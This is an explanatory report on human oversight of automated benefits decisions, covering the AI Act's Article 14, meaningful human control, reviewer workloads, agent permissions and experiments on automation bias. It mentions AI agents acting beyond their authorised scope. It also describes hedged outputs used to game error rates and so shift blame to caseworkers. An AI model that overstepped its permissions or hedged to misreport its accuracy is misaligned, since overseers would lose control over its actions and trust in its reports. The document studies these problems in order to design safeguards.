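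Hedging to avoid blame is harder to detect, because each hedge looks responsible by itself. Suppose the assistant writes, "The applicant may be over the income limit." The vendor can count this as a correct recommendation if the refusal turns out to be right, and as an abstention, because of the word "may", if the refusal turns out to be wrong. This lowers the error rate and leaves the caseworker with the blame. Benchmarks have a similar weakness. AbstentionBench counts caveats as abstention, so its main measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, would reward a model that added caveats to everything. The benchmark therefore also measures how often models abstain on questions they should answer.

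The agency can prevent this in the contract. The software should record each output as an answer or an abstention before anyone knows the correct answer, and a hedged recommendation should count as an answer. The vendor should report coverage next to every error rate. Each deferred case costs the agency 35 euros of staff time, so the contract could make the vendor pay for deferrals above an agreed number.

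## Designing the controls people need

Deferring an application helps the applicant only if the caseworker who receives it can reach a sound decision. She has to know what the assistant did and where it tends to fail, and she needs time to read the file, the authority to overrule the assistant, and a working way to do so before the letter goes out. Someone also has to answer for the result, and in a public agency that should be someone more senior than she is.

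*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reduces such lists to four conditions and holds that oversight is effective only if a person meets all of them. *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation. *Self-control* is control over one's own attention and actions, which an exhausted caseworker may lack even with full powers and information. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. A caseworker whose bonus depends on how many files she closes can meet the other three conditions and still have little reason to look for mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

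Answering for a result involves more than signing it. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) describe accountability as a process with three phases. Someone explains what they did, the person entitled to that explanation questions them, and a judgment follows, which may bring a sanction or a remedy. After a wrong refusal, an appeal body would want to question whoever decided that the assistant could recommend refusals in such cases, because the caseworker can explain only why she accepted this one.

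### Meaningful human control

Wang and Liu recommend the theory of meaningful human control, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or the facts were different. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this condition. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits assistant would have the same defect if it had learned to refuse applications with photographed payslips because most past applicants who sent photographs didn't qualify. "System" here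 includes the people and rules around the software, so an attentive caseworker can supply some of the responsiveness that the software lacks.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this condition without ill will. In their example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the benefits agency, the vendor's engineers might know that the assistant misreads two-month payslips while the head of benefits, who answers for its results, does not.

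The usual objection is that nobody can measure either condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the relevant reasons and the required degree of responsiveness depend on the context, and that people may disagree about whether a system meets the tracking condition. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the framework leaves "understanding" vague, since it could mean knowing how the system usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. He also points out that reasons don't always favour one decision. If two families apply for the last hardship grant, and one has larger debts while the other has more children, either choice may be defensible. The choice alone won't show whether the system responded properly to the reasons.

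*Meaningful human control* (2021) turns the conditions into properties that designers can work on. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, combines drivers' own reports of control with measurements of their behaviour. This is sensible because people can feel in control of a system they never correct.

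The agency can manage with partial tests. It could take 100 old applications, change a relevant fact such as the number of children, and see whether the recommendation changes when the rules require it. Then it could change the surname and see whether the recommendation stays the same. To test tracing, an auditor could ask the head of benefits which kinds of case the assistant gets wrong and compare the answer with the error records. Failing these tests would be good evidence that control isn't meaningful, though passing them wouldn't prove that it is.

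### Approval, monitoring and review

People can intervene before an action, during it or afterwards.

| | Approval before each action | Monitoring with power to intervene | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Approves or rejects each refusal before the letter goes out | Watches the assistant at work and stops a case, or the whole system | Examines finished cases and corrects wrong ones |
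| Suits | Serious actions, in numbers that a person can handle | Processes slow enough to interrupt, with visible signs of trouble | Many small actions that are easy to undo |
| Main weakness | Approval becomes a habit | Attention fades when little goes wrong | The harm may already have happened |

The usual labels for these arrangements are unreliable. "Human in the loop" generally means approval of each action. "Human on the loop" often means live monitoring, but AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, uses it in its human oversight guideline to mean review after the fact. A contract should therefore state what the person does and when.

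Designers can often create time for people to intervene. If the software holds every letter until the next afternoon, a caseworker who notices a strange run of refusals in the morning can still stop them. Without that delay, monitoring would reveal mistakes only after the letters had gone out. The benefits agency could combine all three forms of control by requiring approval for each refusal, setting an alarm for sudden rises in the share of refusals, and reviewing a sample of grants each month.

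### Article 14, item by item

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the human oversight requirements for high-risk systems. The last column applies each item to the benefits assistant.

| Item | What it requires | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | A design, including the interface, that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | A review screen that shows the documents behind each recommendation |
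| 14(2) | Oversight aimed at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse | Precautions against a caseworker approving 50 refusals at once on a Friday afternoon |
| 14(3) | Measures that fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which the provider builds in, identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both | The vendor disables bulk approval, and the agency limits caseloads |
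| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Caseworkers know that the assistant is weak on photographed payslips |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Training includes wrong recommendations that look convincing |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Caseworkers know what "90%" refers to |
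| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A caseworker can grant a benefit when the assistant recommends refusal |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Staff can switch the assistant off and handle applications by hand |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control | Does not apply |

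Article 14(4) covers what the provider's product must enable people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A vendor could therefore satisfy 14(4)(d) with a working override button, but the agency, as deployer, would still have to make sure that caseworkers can use it. Article 14(4)(b) requires only that the product enable people to remain aware of automation bias. A caseworker can be fully aware of that bias and still follow a wrong recommendation, so experiments are needed to test whether caseworkers do.

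Designers also need to define the "safe state" in 14(4)(e) for each system. A machine tool is usually safe once it stops, but stopping a benefits system may leave people without rent money. A safe stop for the agency would continue existing payments and send new applications to a manual queue with enough staff to handle them.

### The draft standard and the Spanish guideline

prEN 18229-3 is the draft European standard meant to supply the detail for Article 14. Its clauses aren't public, but CEN-CENELEC's contents list is. The draft begins with risk scenarios and then has a heading for the "reaction timeframe". Other headings cover cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, the review of oversight assignments, and "overload and conflict", so the committee has at least recognised that an overseer can have too much to do.

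The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It does not list approval before each action as a category, although its clauses may cover it. The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, so it goes beyond the Act's reference to being "aware" of the bias.

It also lists four functions for the people who intervene: disregard, override, reverse, and transition to a safe state. In the ordinary sense of these words, a caseworker disregards a recommendation when she decides from the documents alone. She overrides it when she enters a grant instead of the recommended refusal, and reverses it when she undoes a refusal that has already taken effect. An agency should ask to see each function demonstrated, because software that allows an override before the letter goes out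 may not allow anyone to reverse the decision a week later.

AESIA's guideline, revised on 10 December 2025, is more concrete. It isn't binding, and it grew out of a Spanish pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. One of its two running examples is an automatic system for granting aid to families, much like the benefits assistant. The guideline puts this system in the category where an official validates every proposed amount, because the decision matters greatly to the family and doesn't have to be instant. More generally, AESIA advises against relying only on review afterwards for high-risk systems, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse.

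The guideline also calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for continuing the service if that happens. The system should record both its proposal and the official's final decision. When a family is refused, the system should be able to explain in plain language why, and what would have to change for the family to qualify.

Another proposal is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs so the agency can see whether its staff notice. AESIA restricts this to test environments because a planted error in live work could become a real one. The benefits agency wanted to plant errors among a normal week's cases. To avoid that risk, it could instead use fictitious applicants in a realistic copy of the system, though caseworkers may be more alert if they know it is a test.

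### How many reviewers the agency needs

AESIA usually recommends validating every high-risk action, even when volumes are large, but gives no figure for how many cases one official can handle. Suppose the benefits agency defers the 300 least certain applications each week and a proper review takes 12 minutes, for a total of 60 hours. A single reviewer with 35 hours for casework would have to finish each review in 7 minutes. If she spends 12 minutes on each, she completes 175 a week and the other 125 join a queue.

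Two reviewers have 70 hours between them, enough for an average week. But a week with 380 deferrals takes 76 hours, and when one reviewer is on holiday, the other again has only 7 minutes per case.

The other 700 recommendations also need a human decision if the agency follows the Spanish guideline. At 3 minutes each, they add 35 hours, for a total of 95. Three reviewers nominally have 105 hours, but if holidays, illness and training take up 15% of their time, only 89 hours remain, so the agency needs a fourth reviewer.

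An agency that can afford only one reviewer could defer just 100 cases to her, which take 20 hours at 12 minutes each. That would leave her 15 hours for the other 900 recommendations, or one minute each. Nobody can read an application in a minute, so calling this "human approval" would be false. The agency would do better to admit that it doesn't individually review most grants, check a random sample of them, and spend the reviewer's time on refusals and doubtful cases. If the law requires a human decision in every case, the agency may not have that choice, and would then have to hire more people, make applicants wait, or stop using the assistant for some applications.

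The software can enforce a limit once somebody has set it. It could stop assigning cases to a reviewer at 175 a week and notify the head of the agency when the queue exceeds a week's work. Without such a limit, managers can respond to a backlog by expecting faster reviews without anyone having to decide that 7 minutes is enough for a review.

### Decisions to leave with people from the start

Some decisions shouldn't go to the assistant, such as whether to accuse an applicant of fraud or demand the return of money she has already spent. A fraud accusation can harm her even if the agency later withdraws it. The assistant also shouldn't make recommendations on kinds of cases that nobody has tested it on, such as claims for a new benefit in its first months.

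The rules for hardship payments may tell officials to consider "exceptional circumstances" without defining them, and as Kozlovski argues, the reasons may not settle the matter. An official who chooses between two defensible outcomes can explain the choice and take responsibility for it, and an appeal body can question her. An assistant trained on past decisions would repeat the average of what earlier officials chose, although nobody adopted that average as policy.

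The argument for using the assistant even here is that people can be biased and inconsistent. Two caseworkers may treat the same hardship differently, and a caseworker may be harsher when tired. Sometimes a clearer rule is the better remedy. Otherwise, the agency can have the assistant collect the documents, check the arithmetic and list similar past cases without recommending an outcome, so that the caseworker reaches her own view.

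The agency could also let the assistant approve clear grants but leave every refusal to a person. Most applicants would then get their money sooner, and no one would be refused by software alone. Some people will receive money they aren't entitled to and may have to pay it back, but that usually does less harm than a wrong refusal. EU data protection law reflects a similar concern, since it restricts decisions made by software alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects.

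### Permissions for software agents

An assistant that only makes recommendations gives a caseworker one clear moment to intervene. An agent that also searches tax records, edits the database and sends letters may take 20 steps for each application, or 20,000 steps a week for 1,000 applications. Approving every step would take a caseworker about 56 hours a week, even at 10 seconds per step.

Many programmers already supervise such agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they seem to examine plans more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Anthropic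 published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

Independent evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, the share was still 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. The sample wasn't representative and the answers are self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

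Poorly written approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A benefits agent should ask a caseworker whether to send refusal letters to 14 named applicants, not whether to run a database command, and should add that nobody can recall the letters after 5 pm. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They also recommend showing users what an action will do and whether it can be undone. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. Users should also be able to reject a whole approach,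 so that the agent doesn't come back with a slightly different version of it.

Asking for approval less often would help more. People could approve a plan instead of each step, or software could screen every action and pass only the risky ones to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found the second design only in academic work, but Anthropic's automated check, the default in several of its plans since August, comes close to it. In the company's own experiment, the check blocked far more planted dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

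In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose exercising much of the control before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she gains nothing from the agent, and if she only looks at monthly totals, she won't notice that it has been curt with students. Instead, she writes down rules, values, and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues identify four points where this can fail: the rules may be wrong, the translation into software may distort them, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss the problem.

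The proposal is a philosophical argument, and at least one experiment gives reason for caution. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approval of each action or automated review did. Most of the overreaching actions had explicit human approval. A single simulated day gave participants little chance to revise their policies, which Baum and colleagues consider essential, but an agency shouldn't assume that its first set of rules will work.

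AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that agents had acted outside their authorised scope. The benefits agency should therefore limit what an agent can do as well as what its instructions allow. If an agent has no reason to change bank details, its database account shouldn't be able to change them. An agent with permission to read one applicant's file shouldn't be able to read another's. Software that the agent can't alter has to enforce these limits, because an instruction works only if the agent follows it. The limits don't prevent every mistake, since an agent with permission to send letters can still send the wrong one.

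Designers can then require approval only for steps that are serious or hard to reverse. If the agent needs approval only to send refusal letters, and 200 applications are refused each week, one reviewer working 35 hours a week has about 10 minutes for each letter.

For other steps, the agency can rely on undo, because the database keeps the earlier version of each record and letters wait in an outbox until the evening. But some effects can't be undone this way. Once an applicant has read a refusal and borrowed money, a correction and back payment may not make up for her loss. Designers should therefore classify a step by its effect on people, not by whether the software has an undo command.

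Stopping an agent mid-task can also cause errors. If the agent has sent a letter but not yet recorded the decision, the next caseworker may send a contradictory one. A safe stop prevents the agent from starting new cases, completes or cancels the current step, withdraws the agent's access, and then gives staff a list of unfinished cases. The control has to be separate from the agent, and staff should practise using it, because a stop procedure that depends on one engineer's password fails when that engineer is away.

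### When the overseer takes the blame

A badly designed control can be worse for the overseer than none. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined accidents with complex automated systems and found that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

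The caseworker who signs off every file in 2.4 minutes is in this position. When a newspaper reports a cruel refusal, the agency can say that a trained official approved it, and the vendor can say that its product only makes recommendations. Both statements are true, but together they leave the blame with the caseworker, who has the least influence over the design, the caseload and the error rate.

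In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but US accident investigators criticised its inadequate supervision of its drivers and its lack of safeguards against complacency. The driver was at fault, but her employer had given her a task at which people predictably fail. As Kozlovski points out, naming a safety driver as the responsible person does not satisfy the tracing condition. She also needs the right training and a system that makes it feasible to act on her responsibility.

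Nominal oversight may also affect how overseers see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Their reaction was reasonable, but an agency can't expect people to stay vigilant when they know their decisions make no difference.

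Design can make the limits of a caseworker's control visible. Besides "approve" and "reject", her screen could offer "not enough time to review". If she chose it, the case would go back into the queue, no letter would go out, and the head of the agency would see a weekly count of such cases. The record of each decision could also include her caseload that day and the documents the system showed her. An investigator would then see whether she ignored a warning or never had the chance to read it.

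Baum and colleagues propose that whoever sets an agent's rules should have to answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. At the benefits agency, that is the head, who chose the caseload and the permissions. Answering for the agent means explaining what happened and why the precautions seemed sufficient. This could be unfair to the head if the vendor had concealed a defect, but the explanation may well trace the problem to the vendor.

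The law provides part of this. The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the caseworker. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agency whose caseworkers approve almost everything the system recommends may therefore find it hard to argue that people make its decisions. Compensation is less certain. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A family that lost its home after a wrong refusal would have to rely on national law on public authorities' liability. The agency would then have to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract.

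## Testing whether human oversight catches errors

A caseworker can have enough time, full authority and a working override button and still approve a wrong refusal. Measuring how often she does so requires two numbers, her detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations she catches) and the share of correct recommendations she wrongly overturns.

### How many errors reviewers have to catch

Of the 300 applications that the benefits assistant defers each week, 52 have a wrong recommendation and 248 have a correct one. If reviewers see these recommendations and wrongly overturn 5% of the correct ones, they introduce 12.4 errors a week. The 700 applications that the assistant doesn't defer contain another 28 errors, which the reviewers can't correct.

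| Detection rate | Errors missed among the 300 | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors among the 700 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 | 12 | 28 | 61 |
| 24% | 40 | 12 | 28 | 80 |
| 20% | 42 | 12 | 28 | 82 |

Without any review there would be 80 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% therefore prevent about 19 a week, while reviewers who catch 20% add two, and the agency pays for 60 hours of their work. They break even when they catch as many errors as they create:

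detection rate = share wrongly overturned × (correct cases / wrong cases) = 5% × 248/52 ≈ 24%

The same formula applies to the other 700 cases, of which 672 are correct. Reviewers who overturned 5% of those correct decisions would create about 34 errors, more than the 28 they could catch. If they caught 60% of the errors, they would have to wrongly overturn fewer than 2.5% of the correct decisions for the review to help. The agency requires caseworkers to correct 60 of the 80 errors, which they can't do by reviewing only the 300 deferred cases, because those contain 52 errors. The agency also needs to limit wrong overturns, because otherwise staff could meet the requirement and still make the decisions worse overall.

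### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Laws on human oversight usually assume that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the subject. About half only restrict decisions made "solely" by software, which an agency can avoid by having someone sign off. The others rely on officials' discretion or call for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defines.

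Green argues that people can't do what any of these policies ask. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they tend to pick the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial. Part of the problem is that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

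If that is right, requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score but trusted judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the sentence in the case before it, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change decisions, and then it needs to be good.

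Human oversight also gives the people who make or choose a system someone else to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had chosen the system, and by his own account it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to publish evidence, before it uses an algorithm for serious decisions, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The evidence would come from laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring its staff afterwards. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved reliable, as may be true of the 700 confident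 cases, Green would let the algorithm decide with limited supervision, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

Walter (2023) shares his doubts but draws a narrower conclusion, recommending in a policy brief that human monitors be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that people have corrected self-driving cars and spotted chatbots' mistakes. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

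*Better together* suggests a different reply, since it connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as accurate decisions. An applicant may reasonably want a person to listen to her and answer for the result, even if that person catches no more errors than software would. That is a good reason to employ a caseworker, but it doesn't justify presenting the caseworker as a safeguard against errors.

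The agency also has to consider what it would do without the assistant. If caseworkers made 100 errors a week before they had it, 82 errors with it is still an improvement. Green's proposal allows for this comparison, since he asks whether the algorithm improves human decisions. No experiment can settle his remaining objection, which is that good oversight of an unjust policy only makes the policy run more smoothly.

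### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

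The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). For decisions between fixed options, which resemble a choice to grant or refuse, the loss was slightly larger, at −0.27. Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference on average, so a better screen may not solve the problem.

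Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and most of the tasks were set up for research. A law that requires a human decision may also rule out using the AI alone. In that case the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and people using AI usually do better.

In 2024 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a large experiment on whether professionals correct discriminatory AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained AI models on the results. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person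 they picked performed well.

Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, but they were still as likely to follow it as the second group was to follow the fair AI. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair AI favoured neither gender but still favoured Germans, and those with the generic AI favoured men over women and Germans over Italians.

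Participants didn't follow either AI closely, so automation bias is a poor description of the result. Even when an AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. The professionals rejected much useful advice, yet some of the bias still affected their choices. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The choices were hypothetical and earned participants only a few euros, so the exact percentages may not hold in a real bank.

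### Experiments with doctors

Medicine has the most direct measurements of whether people catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

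| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a detection rate. If benefits caseworkers performed like the inexperienced radiologists, review would leave 82 errors a week, and if they performed like the most experienced ones, it would leave about 69. These figures may not transfer directly, because checking payslips differs from reading mammograms, and a tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases after a perfect start is unusually misleading. Still, experience helped a great deal without solving the problem, which is a concern for any agency that gives review to its newest staff.

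Studies with language models have found failures in both directions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently left much good advice unused.

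Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a trial to test whether physicians rely too heavily on ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All 44 participants had training in the use of AI and could choose whether to consult the recommendations. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that, despite their training, this group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for physicians whose recommendations had no errors.

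Results from 2026 look better at first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' accuracy fell in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%) after they saw the AI's output, and that improvements were more common.

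That 0.6% is a good result for patients, but it is weak evidence of how well pathologists catch the AI's errors, because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. In 12 of those, pathologists adopted the AI's error, which is the strict definition of harm. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. Vendors will prefer to quote the smaller figure, so buyers should ask what reviewers did when the system was wrong.

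In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI in moving their estimate across the relevant 25% threshold. This corrected 29 errors but replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, which Green considers a promising remedy, evidently didn't fully protect these experts.

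There is some contrary evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance with those of physicians who didn't. An automatic classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's views wholesale. However, this similarity doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a serious mistake in the chatbot's report.

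### Where people improved on the machine

Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether people or the AI were better at a task mattered more than most other conditions. Combining them beat either alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one research project, an AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds in images and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone identified 81% of the bird images correctly, and 90% with the AI's help. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

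Reviewers can also catch errors because they have information that the software lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's risk tool show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score seemed strange.

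Both findings support the way the benefits agency defers cases. The assistant is right on 92% of all 1,000 cases, and few caseworkers would beat that. It is right on only 83% of the 300 deferred cases, and caseworkers who can phone the applicant or the applicant's employer may well do better. But caseworkers may also find these cases harder than average, so the agency should measure their accuracy on them without the assistant before assuming they do better.

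### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight. One is a checklist, which an auditor could complete in an afternoon by asking whether reviewers have been told about automation bias, have had training and have a stop button. The benefits agency could pass all three checks while its reviewers catch 20% of the errors and make the decisions worse.

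The alternative is an experiment in which reviewers work with the system and testers count the errors they catch. This measures oversight directly, but it takes people who know how to design such studies. Results for hiring managers don't carry over to caseworkers, and results for salaried applicants may not carry over to self-employed ones. Comparing alternative designs is even more demanding. A team that included two of Qazi's co-authors, Sheikh and Alizai, needed a trial with 72 physicians, who each assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, to evaluate one behavioural nudge against automation bias.

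Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. This order makes sense because a system without a working override fails the checklist, and no experiment is needed. But for decisions as serious as a refusal of benefits, a completed checklist should always leave doubt about whether the overseer will detect errors. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

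### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Article 14 requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* how hard it would be to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and although courts do establish some states of mind, such as criminal intent, they would have little evidence of this one.

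Suppose a caseworker approved the wrong refusal in case 417 after 40 seconds. She may have trusted the assistant too much, but she may also have been tired, misread the payslip herself, or known the applicant's file from an earlier claim. We can't tell which explanation is right from one decision, because psychologists identify a bias from a pattern across many decisions, usually in an experiment. Re-enacting the agency's working conditions for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who would examine the instructions, the workload and the time stamps in the logs.

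Courts may also lack a correct answer to compare the decision with. Suppose a provider treats a recruitment tool as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. The employer's reviewer lets the result stand because she considers the selection fair. Whether she over-relied on the tool depends on which standard of fairness applies, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's percentage.

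The duty also falls on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions but not the caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning notice is not enough and that the reviewer's actual awareness is the provider's concern, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think deployers plausibly have a duty too, based on the Act's staffing requirements. The courts have not tested either interpretation.

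Awareness may be the wrong target, since the physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial already had AI training and the professionals with the generic AI had an explicit warning. The Act names only automation bias, although the Joint Research Centre's participants mostly had the opposite problem. A provider that warns too strongly against automation bias could encourage reviewers to overturn correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will require it, because of the cost.

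### A test with planted errors

The workload would be manageable for the benefits agency. It could prepare 350 fictitious applications in a copy of its system, 60 with a wrong recommendation and 290 with a correct one, which is about the same mix as in real deferred cases. Reviewing them at 12 minutes each would take 70 hours, or a week's casework for two people. Preparing convincing files would take longer, but the agency can adapt old ones.

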